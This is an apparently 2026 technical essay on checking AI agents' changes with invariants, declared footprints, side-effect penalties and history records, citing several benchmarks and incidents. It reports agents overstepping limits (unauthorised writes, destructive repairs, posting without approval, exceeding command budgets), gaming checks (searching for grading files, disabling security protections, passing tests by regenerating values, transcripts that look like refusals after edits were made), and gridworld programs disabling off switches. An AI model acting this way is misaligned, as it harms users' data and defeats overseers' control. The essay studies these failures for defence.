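Stedi could write its rule because it knew what it had promised. Many customers cannot say in advance what "correct" means for a policy, but they can recognise access that should not exist. Backes and colleagues therefore replaced "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". Their tool produces a short list of findings, and a person decides whether the access in each one is intended.

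Their example is a policy with three statements:

1. Allow requests from the networks vpc-a and vpc-b.
2. Allow requests from organisation o-2.
3. Deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from organisation o-1.

The three statements have to be judged together, because the third removes some of the access that the other two grant. Trying every request is also impossible, because AWS has 10¹² possible account numbers and IPv6 has 2¹²⁸ possible addresses.

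The policy mentions only two networks and two organisations, however, so it treats all other networks alike and all other organisations alike. That leaves nine groups of requests, and one solver query settles each group.

| | From o-1 | From o-2 | From any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| From vpc-b | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| From any other network | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

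Reporting the five allowed groups would be accurate but clumsy, since the whole top row is "anyone on vpc-a". Real policies have many more fields, and each one multiplies the number of groups. Stratified abstraction starts from the broadest description and narrows it only where necessary. For each description, it checks whether the policy allows any request that fits it but none of the narrower descriptions directly below. If so, it reports the description as a finding; otherwise, it splits the description.

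1. It starts with "any network, any organisation". The narrower descriptions are vpc-a, vpc-b, o-1 and o-2, each with the other field left open. The only requests outside all four come from another network and another organisation, and the policy refuses those. The algorithm splits the description.
2. For "vpc-a, any organisation", the test case is a request from vpc-a and an unnamed organisation. The policy allows it, so this is a finding. "Any network, o-2" is also a finding, because the policy allows o-2 from an unnamed network. The policy refuses the corresponding test cases for "vpc-b, any organisation" and "any network, o-1", so the algorithm splits both.
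3. Splitting produces combinations of one named network and one named organisation. All but one of these fall within the two findings. The exception is "vpc-b and o-1", which the policy allows, so it becomes the last finding.

The algorithm has used six queries, compared with nine for the full table, and the person sees three lines:

- Anyone on vpc-a has access.
- Anyone in o-2 has access.
- Anyone in o-1 has access from vpc-b.

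Backes and colleagues prove three properties of these lists. Every request that the policy allows fits at least one finding, so a person who accepts every finding has accepted everything the policy grants. Each finding contains at least one allowed request that no narrower description covers, which prevents a useless answer such as "everyone may have access". Removing any finding would leave some of the described requests uncovered. They tested the algorithm on 165 of the more complicated policies in use at AWS, up to 810 lines long. For all but one, it took less than 430 milliseconds per finding.

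The findings are slightly too broad. "Anyone in o-2" includes people who connect from vpc-b, even though the policy refuses them. An exact list would need exceptions, which Amazon's engineers left out to keep the findings easy to understand.

This matters when an agent edits the policy later. Suppose it changes statement 3 to read "unless they come from o-1 or o-2". This newly allows people in o-2 to connect from vpc-b. Running the algorithm again produces the same three findings, so a gate that alerts a person only to new findings would not alert anyone. The new access is within the person's earlier approval of "anyone in o-2", but if the operator wants to detect it, the gate also needs the "no new access" comparison.

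AWS customers see these findings in Access Analyzer, which runs the algorithm again whenever a policy changes. They archive the findings for access they intended and fix the rest. The archived findings record what access the organisation considers acceptable, without anyone having to write a formula. But this record can become outdated. When a contract with a partner ends, the finding for the partner's access stays archived until someone remembers it. The findings also cover only access that exists, so they cannot alert anyone to a payroll system that has lost access to a file it needs.

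### Rules drafted by a language model

Judging facts works for access, where a tool can compute all the relevant facts. Many business rules are already written in English. LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company that plans to use AWS Greenlight, must follow thousands of policies that government agencies, investors and banks issue to lenders, according to Pogorelec. Greenlight's language model can draft formal rules from such documents and from logs of an agent's tool calls.

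Some invariants have to be drawn from company policies. The analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that most companies' policies sit in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees or in exceptions that nobody recorded. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst, adds that security, legal, communications and finance staff have to agree on the rules before anyone can formalise them. A refund limit is easy to express as an invariant, but a person still has to apply an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

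Even a clear document can be mistranslated into invariants. In a December 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, André Platzer, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, objects that one can never be sure informal English was translated correctly. A solver can compare two formulas, but an English sentence is not a formula, so no proof can show that an invariant matches it.

Suppose a company's handbook allows support agents to refund a customer up to $100. A model could draft either of these rules:

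- Per-refund rule: each refund is at most $100.
- Running-total rule: all refunds to one customer add up to at most $100.

As with the refund limit in AgentCore, only a limit on the running total stops three $90 refunds to one customer. Suppose the company wanted that limit, but the model drafted a rule that limits each refund separately. Operators can look for this mistake in several ways.

One is to replay past actions. Greenlight shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and Nidus can test a candidate rule on earlier versions of its document. Replay is good at exposing rules that are too strict, such as a draft that would have blocked 400 refunds that managers were happy with. It doesn't expose a rule that is too weak, because such a rule blocks nothing. If no customer in the log received two refunds, the two drafts give identical results on every recorded call. Replay is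 also reliable only if past behaviour was acceptable. Nidus labels a rule "over-constrained" when an earlier state breaks it, but that state may have contained a violation that nobody noticed.

Conflict detection finds rules that cannot all hold together. If one rule requires same-day refunds and another requires a two-day review of every refund, a solver can prove that no refund can satisfy both. In Nidus, Z3 runs this kind of test when someone adds rules to a guidebook. As Dickson puts it, mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. The test would not help with the handbook, because each draft is consistent with itself and with most other rules a company might have.

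The third check is to show a person some examples along with the rule's verdict on each. Someone in finance who sees "three $90 refunds to one customer: allowed" will spot the mistake without reading any logic. Stedi found the problem with its read-only role in a similar way, by writing down the result it expected for each role and looking for a mismatch. This is the only one of the three checks that compares the rule with what people want. It depends on choosing the right examples, since a hundred single refunds would not reveal the mistake with repeated refunds.

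A solver can help choose them. If two models draft the rule independently, the solver can search for a case that one draft allows and the other refuses, just as it compares an old policy with a new one. Here it would return a customer with several refunds, and finance has to decide how the rule treats that case. If both models misread the handbook in the same way, the search won't reveal the mistake.

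Platzer's objection therefore holds in principle, but how much risk remains in practice depends on how much a person has to interpret. A reviewer who sees "organisation o-2 has access" is unlikely to misunderstand it, while one who approves 300 drafted rules is trusting the model to have written most of them correctly.

The risk also continues after deployment. Greenlight can propose new rules from records of the agent's recent activity, for people to review and approve. Harmful activity that nobody noticed looks normal in those records. An attacker who can plant text in the source documents might influence the rules as well as the agent. It would be sensible to compare each update with the current rules and look more closely at any change that allows something new.

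### Measuring completeness by breaking the system

Reviewing rules one at a time does not reveal which rules are missing. Engineers can estimate how much the rules miss by damaging a copy of the system in different ways and counting how often the gate rejects the result. Software engineers evaluate test suites the same way in mutation testing, where they insert faults into a program and count how many the tests detect.

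By this measure, the Rego rule against public buckets catches one of the three breakages. It rejects a policy that grants access to "*" but misses the same grant written as {"AWS": "*"}, and it misses the public file.

Gorinevski ran a larger version of this test on Nidus. He took a small test document with 49 removable elements and tried to remove each one through the normal route for edits. Nidus rejected 32 of the 49 removals, or 65%.

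| Element removed | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trace (a link from a requirement to the part of the design that meets it) | 11 | 11 |
| Component | 6 | 6 |
| Design element | 6 | 6 |
| Requirement | 11 | 9 |
| Connector (a data flow between two components) | 5 | 0 |
| Rule | 10 | 0 |

The pattern follows from how the rules work. One rule requires every connector to refer to components that exist. If an agent removes a component and leaves a connector that refers to it, the change violates the rule. If the agent removes the connector instead, the change passes because every remaining element is still consistent. Consistency rules are therefore good at finding broken references but poor at detecting missing elements. They would also miss a change to a cloud account that deletes both an alarm and the only setting that mentions it.

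Gorinevski closed the connector gap by adding a rule that connectors must continue to exist. He attributes the ten missed rules to the test set-up, because the production version marks its rules as immutable and the test document did not. Excluding those ten, the system refused 32 of 39 removals, or 82%.

Those ten removals are still the most instructive result for a gate, because an agent that can delete rules can make any change it likes in the next step, and both steps pass. The gate needs the before-and-after rule "No edit removes or weakens a rule" as much as it needs any invariant on the system itself. In a separate test, Gorinevski added an immutable rule, tried to break it and then tried to remove it, and Nidus refused both attempts. The drawback is that a mistaken rule becomes equally hard to remove, so someone other than the agent needs a way to correct it.

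A score of this kind depends on which breakages are on the list. Gorinevski's list has only single removals, so it omits harmful additions and combinations of edits. Adding a rule for each missed breakage and rerunning the test will raise the score, but those rules will have been written to fit the test. A list from an outside source, such as Datadog Security Labs' collection of privilege escalation routes, is better evidence. The test should also include some harmless changes, since a gate that refuses everything would catch every breakage.

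Gorinevski describes Nidus as sound for the rules it has, but not complete. His production document had 238 rules, and checking an ordinary edit took about half a second. All the evidence comes from one organisation's own projects, so it is a better guide to how to take the measurement than to what other systems would score.

### Whether anyone can specify harm in general

Each rule so far concerns a definite object, such as a bucket, a role or a refund. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) goes much further and proposes quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model corresponds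 to T in the gate's notation, and the specification corresponds to I. The paper argues that such an approach is necessary because testing and similar methods cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects mainly to the world model. A proof about symbols holds for the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. He argues that for the most serious threats, nobody has an accurate enough model or can measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts limits on what the approach can cover but disputes that good enough models and specifications are out of reach.

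The objection is much weaker for a cloud account. Access policies and settings are already symbols, and software decides each request by reading them, so Amazon could test its model of the authorization engine directly against the real one. No comparable test exists for a model of how advice affects the person who follows it.

Specification would be difficult even with a perfect world model. A checker cannot evaluate "no one is harmed" until someone defines harm in terms of things the model represents. A company can substitute "no customer data is publicly readable", which is easy to test but leaves out most of the ways to harm a customer. Defenders of the approach can reply that a specification need not capture everything people value, and that excluding even a few catastrophes would be very useful. This is persuasive where someone can describe the catastrophe precisely, but the guarantee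 would not cover anything the specification leaves out.

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that the model Opus 5.5 had translated the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into the formal languages Lean and TLA+. The translation led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this as a way to find bugs but point out that it does not establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model of the system and the choice of assumptions. Zelkova's developers had reached a similar conclusion about access policies years before language models could write proofs.

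Some properties are also awkward to express. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verifying a property requires having one. TLA+ describes a system as a set of possible sequences of states, and its formulas can say that something is always true, true in the next state or true eventually. "Always" is enough for an invariant, and "next" is enough for a before-and-after rule. But each formula applies to one sequence at a time. "Outsiders learn nothing about the unreleased results" is a claim about two sequences, because it means that outsiders would have seen exactly the same thing if the results had been different. Engineers can sometimes express such a property by modelling two copies of the system side by side, but this makes the state larger and the rule harder to read.

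Claims about harm often have this form, because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The resulting state shows only what happened, so a checker that reads nothing else can't make the comparison.

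## Limiting side effects that nobody listed

An invariant protects only what its author thought of. A gate can protect some of the rest by limiting how far the resulting state may differ from the current one. The task determines what may change, and the gate rejects any other change as a side effect, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

### The declared footprint

A footprint is the list of items a task may change, such as one row of a table or one setting on a function. If F is the footprint, s the current state and s′ the resulting state, the rule is:

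D(s, s′): for every item x outside F, s′(x) = s(x).

An item that exists only before or only after the change counts as different, so the rule also covers additions and deletions. Like the rule "no one gains access they lacked", it holds across whole sequences of changes.

A person or a trusted program has to derive the footprint from the task. The agent should not write its own, because an attacker could plant instructions that make the agent widen it.

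*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this rule to grade agents that work on copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar. The software records the database tables before and after each task, then lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed. Every difference must match an expected change or fall in an ignored field, such as the time of the last edit. Any other difference reduces the task's score to zero, however much of the work the agent completed.

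The benchmark compares the tables after the agent has finished. A gate can make the same comparison inside a database transaction, before it commits the change.

### A worked example

A customer named Lee asks a shop to send order 17 to 8 Mill Lane. The footprint contains the address on order 17 and the time of that row's last edit. The agent writes a statement that changes the address on all of Lee's orders. The gate runs the statement inside a transaction and compares the addresses.

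| Order | Customer | Address before | Address after | In the footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Lee | 3 Elm Road | 8 Mill Lane | Yes |
| 18 | Lee | 40 Dock Street | 8 Mill Lane | No |
| 19 | Ortiz | 5 Hill Close | 5 Hill Close | Unchanged |

Order 18 is a present for Lee's sister. The gate rolls back the transaction and returns a counterexample showing that the address on order 18 would change. The agent then submits a statement that names order 17. The comparison finds only permitted changes, so the gate commits them.

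An invariant such as "every order has a valid address" would have allowed the first statement. The footprint rule blocks it even if nobody foresaw that an agent might redirect a gift.

The comparison must show only the agent's changes. If a colleague edits order 19 at the same time and the gate compares the live tables, the colleague's edit will look like a side effect of the agent's change. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by giving each run its own fresh database. A live gate needs a transaction that hides other people's edits until the comparison is complete.

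### Legitimate changes that the rule refuses

Suppose the shop's database recalculates the delivery fee and adds a line to an audit log whenever an address changes. Both changes are correct, but neither is in the footprint, so the gate rejects even the corrected statement. The agent can't repair its proposal because the database makes the extra changes.

The operator can add exceptions. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, permits a small set of bookkeeping writes beyond those the user authorised. But if a broad exception adds the delivery fee on every order to the footprint, the agent can set any fee. A tighter exception lets the fee on order 17 change only to the amount that the shop's formula gives for the new address. Someone then has to write such a rule for every knock-on change, which is much of the work the footprint was meant to avoid.

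Another option is to check only the agent's own requests and ignore how the system responds, as *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) does. The paper acknowledges that an unintended write, which affects one record in its tests, could trigger further changes in a system whose business rules react to edits. An audit of requests would miss those further changes, which a comparison of system states would include.

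Checking requests can catch side effects that comparing system states would miss. For example, if an agent sends an email and then deletes it from the "sent" folder, the mailbox may look the same before and after, although the recipient has the message. A thorough gate would therefore check both the requests and the difference between the states.

### Harm inside the footprint

A footprint limits where changes can occur but not what they are. If planted text makes the agent enter an attacker's address on order 17, the comparison finds one permitted change, so the gate commits it.

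The operator can prevent this by also specifying the new value. Pysklo and colleagues specify the expected values and the number of matching rows, so their check would also catch an agent that creates the same record twice. They can specify these because the benchmark's designers know the right answer to each task. For a task such as "repair this database", nobody knows the final contents in advance, and the footprint has to include the data that most needs protection.

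*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from infrastructure repair. In one task, the agent has to recover a database using its write-ahead log, a file that holds recent changes until the database merges them into its main file. Opening the database before copying the log can trigger a merge that discards the pages needed for the recovery. In other tasks, agents deleted live data from a node in a storage cluster, or wiped a node, to make it rejoin. All this data belonged to the systems the agents were supposed to repair.

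People can also disagree about the right footprint. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two of her messages have that subject. The benchmark permits no writes until the agent has asked which one the user means. Three outside annotators reviewed a sample of writes. They reached a clear majority on 78, agreeing with the benchmark on 72 of those, and reached no majority on the others. They thought a question was necessary in only 10 of 13 tasks that the benchmark treats as ambiguous.

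### How often agents cause side effects

AppWorld, a benchmark Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of whether language-model agents make collateral changes. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. The average task takes about ten calls to the apps. Hand-written assertions check the final database, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* notes that they look for unexpected modifications as well as the requested result.

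A combined pass mark hides how often an agent completes a task but damages something else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures task completion and damage separately. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2% of runs, and about half of those runs had effects visible outside the organisation. The rate depended heavily on the type of task.

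| Source of the risk | Example | Runs with an unauthorised write |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Two emails match the description | 38.8% |
| Tempting extra work | A customer's email has a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Similar-looking target | A newer email resembles the right one | 7.8% |
| Change that spreads | Moving a meeting sends invitations to outsiders | 6.5% |

Among runs that met the task's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised write. This figure is somewhat inflated because the ambiguous tasks have no goal to fail, so every run on them counts as successful. Excluding those tasks, the rate is 4.1%. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed similar shares of the tasks, but Qwen made unauthorised writes in 25.9% of runs and Gemini in 5.5%.

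These figures measure writes outside the permitted set, whether or not those writes would harm anyone. Requiring confirmation reduced the rate by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of runs in which they met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) shows why a gate has to compare the whole state. In a task on change-request records, three models made 20 damaging edits. Of these, 18 changed other parts of the record, such as the description or the implementation plan, and left the status field alone. The test environment's own checker scored those 18 runs as successes because it checked only the field named in the goal. A comparison of the full state found the damage. In some other runs, the agent's transcript read like a safe refusal although the agent had already changed the record.

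#### ANI-Gamut: isolation between tenants

In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) tested agents that configure a network shared by many customers. They compared several ways of making changes, from a raw command line to a typed request that software validates and applies as a transaction. The test counted an existing service as damaged if any of the conditions set for it stopped holding. This criterion is more lenient than a footprint rule because it permits any change that leaves other services working.

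| Test | Raw command line succeeds | Typed request succeeds | Runs that damaged another tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a service | 4 of 20 | Not tested | 0 |
| Changing a live network | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Adding a service during faults | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Agents using two intermediate interfaces also caused no damage. Bracciale and colleagues say this is because struggling agents abandoned the task instead of breaking other services, and because the network kept each tenant's routing separate. One of the interfaces had a list of forbidden commands, but it made no difference to safety because the separate routing already prevented the damage.

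Isolation enforces part of a footprint without comparing states, because the agent can't change resources it can't reach. The operator also doesn't have to predict every knock-on effect, provided the effects stay within the same tenant. But isolation doesn't protect data inside that tenant or anything that tenants share. Bracciale and colleagues note that a careless command could still break a shared firewall rule set, though they did not test this.

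There were also only 88 runs across all interfaces and tasks. Even if we treat them as one sample, zero damaging runs in 88 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Bracciale and colleagues suggest that a network operator would need a rate closer to one in 100,000.

#### InfraBench: destructive repairs

Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 repair tasks, with three attempts at each. A language model then reviewed the action logs, available for 515 attempts, and flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Of these, 22 searched for the benchmark's grading files, two switched off security protections and three destroyed files or data.

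The review flagged three destructive commands among more than 16,000, in two of the 18 combinations, but it was incomplete, so an unflagged command was not necessarily safe. Checks on the resulting systems, together with the logs, showed that in 13 of the combinations, at least one attempt destroyed evidence during diagnosis, for example when an agent opened the database too early. Opening a database looks like a harmless read, so a per-action check could easily allow it.

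In another task, some agents repaired a broken trust relationship between servers but made a neighbouring server unreachable. A footprint that excluded the neighbour would catch this, as long as the checker represents the neighbour's connections.

InfraBench also measured unfinished work. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked but only 38.9% of the cleanup checks, which came from two tasks. In one of these tasks, agents almost always left a marker showing that the incident was still open. A footprint rule can't detect this because an item that should have changed but didn't is the same before and after. Detecting it requires a separate rule about what the task must achieve.

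### Measuring impact without a footprint

Each task needs its own footprint. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, have looked for a general measure of impact that needs no such list. The program receives its usual reward minus a penalty:

reward − β × d(s, b)

Here s is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Some irreversible changes are necessary, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, and a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. But a large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for serious damage, so a gate that used such a measure would need a fixed limit on d.

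#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many future states an action puts out of reach:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ_y max(R(b, y) − R(s, y), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum is over every y in S. R(x, y) measures how easily the program can get from state x to state y. In a predictable world, R(x, y) is γᴺ if the shortest route takes N steps, and 0 if no route exists. The discount γ is at most 1. If γ equals 1, only permanent losses count.

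A room with two vases has four possible states if we consider only whether each vase is broken. With both vases intact, the program can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both leaves one reachable state and raises the penalty to 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the program can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase and adds nothing for the second.

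Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the program has to move a box to reach its goal. The shortest route traps the box in a corner for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it retrievable. The program takes the short route when there is no penalty and the longer one under the relative reachability penalty. The simpler measure fails here because neither route allows the exact starting position to be restored, so both get the maximum penalty.

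#### Which state to compare with

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own.

| Baseline | What the program compares with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the program began | It prevents changes that other people want |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | It can miss delayed effects |

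When side effects are measured against the starting state, a program in a simulated sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the program had done nothing. With this baseline, a program earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the rescue.

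Stepwise inaction avoids both problems but can miss delayed effects. If the program puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact immediately afterwards, and by the time it breaks, it is already on the belt in the baseline too. Delayed effects can be caught by simulating inaction for some time from both the state after the action and the state without it, then comparing the results. Inaction may still be a poor standard. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes, so the measure would not penalise spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

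#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the program could still earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting slightly less. Let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

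New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the program does nothing, and 4 and 8 if it acts. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ = 0.67, an action that earns a reward of 1 scores 1 − 0.67 × 8/16, or about 0.67. The program would instead choose an action that earns the same reward with a smaller penalty, if one is available.

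The formula penalizes gains as well as losses. A program that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects.

They tested the method in five gridworlds.

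| Desired behaviour | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a box retrievable | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Leave the off switch alone | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Don't undo a rescue | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Don't block a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In this test, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five if it uses stepwise inaction and also penalises gains, so the results in the table reflect those two choices more than the difference between states and goals.

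The successful version also had a perfect model of each world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test. With its settings, the penalty for disabling the switch should have been about 250 points before scaling, but it was only 1 because the program compared disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later.

### Why these measures have not become gates

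Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible in a gridworld but not in a cloud account. Thirty on/off settings give about a billion states and 10¹⁸ pairs. Attainable utility preservation avoids comparing pairs but has to learn a value function for each auxiliary goal. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that both approaches remain limited to simple settings, partly because an agent in an open-ended environment can't observe the whole state.

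Choosing the weight of the penalty, β, is also difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values in each gridworld and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers wanted. An operator can't choose β this way when nobody can list all the harms, because there is no such score to check against.

The measures can also miss harm that the model of the system leaves out. If an agent makes a customer-data bucket public, it can make the bucket private again a moment later. In a model that contains only the account's settings, every state is therefore still reachable, and relative reachability with γ = 1 gives no penalty. But strangers may have copied the data while the bucket was public, and that can't be undone.

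Since 2025, researchers have adapted the penalty to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models. For each proposed action, their system adds up how far each evaluator's score differs from its score for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty is this sum multiplied by a weight, which the system increases after each harmful outcome. The system subtracts the penalty from the agent's own score for the action, then chooses the action with the highest result.

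In a modified coding benchmark, weaker evaluators restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to be misaligned. The method also reduced ethical violations in text-based games. It does not calculate reachable states or attainable rewards, so the penalty is only as informative as the evaluators' scores. Its guarantee concerns the average rate of bad outcomes over a long run, which would be too weak for a gate that has to prevent even a single irreversible leak.

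Applying the original measures would require a model of how each action changes the system. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such a model. Five language models each described nine simple games three times, listing the players, states, actions and outcomes. Of the 135 descriptions, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it in 8 of 27 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in one.

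Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because two models can divide the same situation into states differently. But if a description omits an action that destroys data, or includes a nonexistent way to restore it, the program will calculate the wrong penalty without reporting an error.

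## What the check misses, in principle and in documented incidents

Invariants and footprint rules both judge a change by the states before and after it. They can miss harm for four reasons.

- The harm lies in the history. An agent makes a bucket public, a stranger copies the files, and the agent closes the bucket again. Every setting is back where it started, but the stranger still has the files.
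- The harm lies outside the modelled state. An agent tells a customer by email that a valid refund claim has expired. No setting changes, and the customer gives up.
- The harm depends on purpose. A public bucket is right for a website and wrong for medical records.
- The change never passed the gate. An agent finds an administrator's key on a laptop and calls the cloud provider directly.

In the first three cases, the gate lacks the fact that determines whether the change is harmful. Heng proves that a decision-maker can always act correctly if and only if all the situations that look the same to it share a correct action. Suppose a website's storage bucket and a hospital's have identical settings, and the gate checks only those settings. It should allow public access to the website's bucket and refuse it for the hospital's, so any fixed answer is wrong for one of them.

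### Missing facts about people and purposes

In March 2026, according to The Information, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee then followed the advice, which let unauthorised engineers see large amounts of company data for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data.

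A gate that compared access settings before and after the agent's post would have found no difference. The exposure came when a person acted on the post. If that action changed an access setting, a gate with the rule "no one gains access they lacked" could have refused it, provided the gate covered employees as well as agents. Such a gate can stop some of the harm that bad advice causes inside the system, but not harm outside it, such as a customer abandoning a valid claim.

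Purpose is easier to add to the state. Engineers can label each bucket with its use, as in the earlier customer-data example, so the gate can treat the hospital's bucket differently from the website's. But the label has to stay correct. If the hospital's web team copies a spreadsheet of appointments into the website's bucket, the bucket is still labeled "website" and the gate allows the upload. Labels also don't record why someone uses a resource. A doctor may read a patient's record to treat the patient but not out of curiosity, and the record is the same after either reading.

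Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, divide these problems into a requirement gap, between what people want and the written requirements, and a model gap, between the real world and the checker's model of it. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores and returns data. It raised throughput about sixfold and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the program must keep whatever values its users supply.

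Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that either gap is closed for a system that keeps changing. People often discover what they want only when they see behaviour they dislike. A company might realise that it wants human approval for large refunds only after an agent has paid a four-figure one. A more detailed model doesn't solve this, because someone still has to ask what it leaves out. The gaps can close for a narrow property with fixed conditions, such as whether a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers correctly. Cloud settings are almost that exact, but how people use a storage bucket is much harder to specify.

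### Adding history to the state

A checker can catch some harms in the history by storing a record of the past, h, alongside the state s. A change a turns the pair (s, h) into (T(s, a), U(h, s, a)), where U updates the record. An invariant can then refer to both s and h. The induction from the first section still holds, because the pair is a larger state.

Suppose an engineer accidentally makes a file with a database password public for a minute. Once the file is private again, its settings pass every check. But if h marks the password as exposed, the invariant "no working password has ever been public" fails even after the file is made private, until someone replaces the password.

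A running total is another simple record. In one test, Heng allowed a team of three agents 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times as many commands as allowed. When Heng showed the agents the live count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Average progress on the task did not fall, though five runs are too few to rule out a decline.

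A record of past changes also helps when someone reverses an agent's work. In a simulated phone company, Heng undid an agent's completed change without telling it. The agent treated the job as done, and policy checks on each call found nothing wrong. Agents with these checks scored 0.07 out of 1. When software that recorded the completed change sent the agent one notice, the agent redid the work in all 15 episodes and scored 1.00.

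Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, study failures of this kind in general. Their model, like the gate's, has states and actions that change them. A local check decides whether each action may run, based on the action and the current state. A global policy describes what the user authorised for the whole task. It has five requirements:

- The agent's actions stay within the task.
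- What the agent discloses depends only on information that its purpose allows it to use.
- Its outputs don't draw on untrusted or unrelated sources in forbidden ways.
- Its disclosures stay within the user's consent, both singly and in total.
- It uses delegated authority only after someone has confirmed that the authority still applies.

A compositional authorization failure occurs when every action passes the local check but the actions together break the global policy. Pandey and colleagues tested one such failure by giving an agent running the open model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the disclosures together could exceed the user's consent.

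| Guard | Runs that disclosed too much |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the stated purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 of 60 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The running total prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma 4, never disclosed too much under any of the guards, so how often the problem arises depends on the model.

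A record of this kind works only for events that the checker observes. Kubernetes admission control, for example, doesn't process read requests, so it can't keep a total of what an agent has read. When a bucket becomes public, the owner may not know whether anyone copied the files, so a cautious checker must treat them as copied. Restrictions based on the record also tend to accumulate. Under the rule "an agent that has read confidential data may not email outsiders", an agent that runs for weeks will eventually read something confidential and lose the ability to send any outside email.

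### Rules that compare two runs

Even a complete record of one run is not enough to check some rules. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that schedules a team meeting. The user lets it share which times are free but not why the other times are busy. Two runs might go as follows.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
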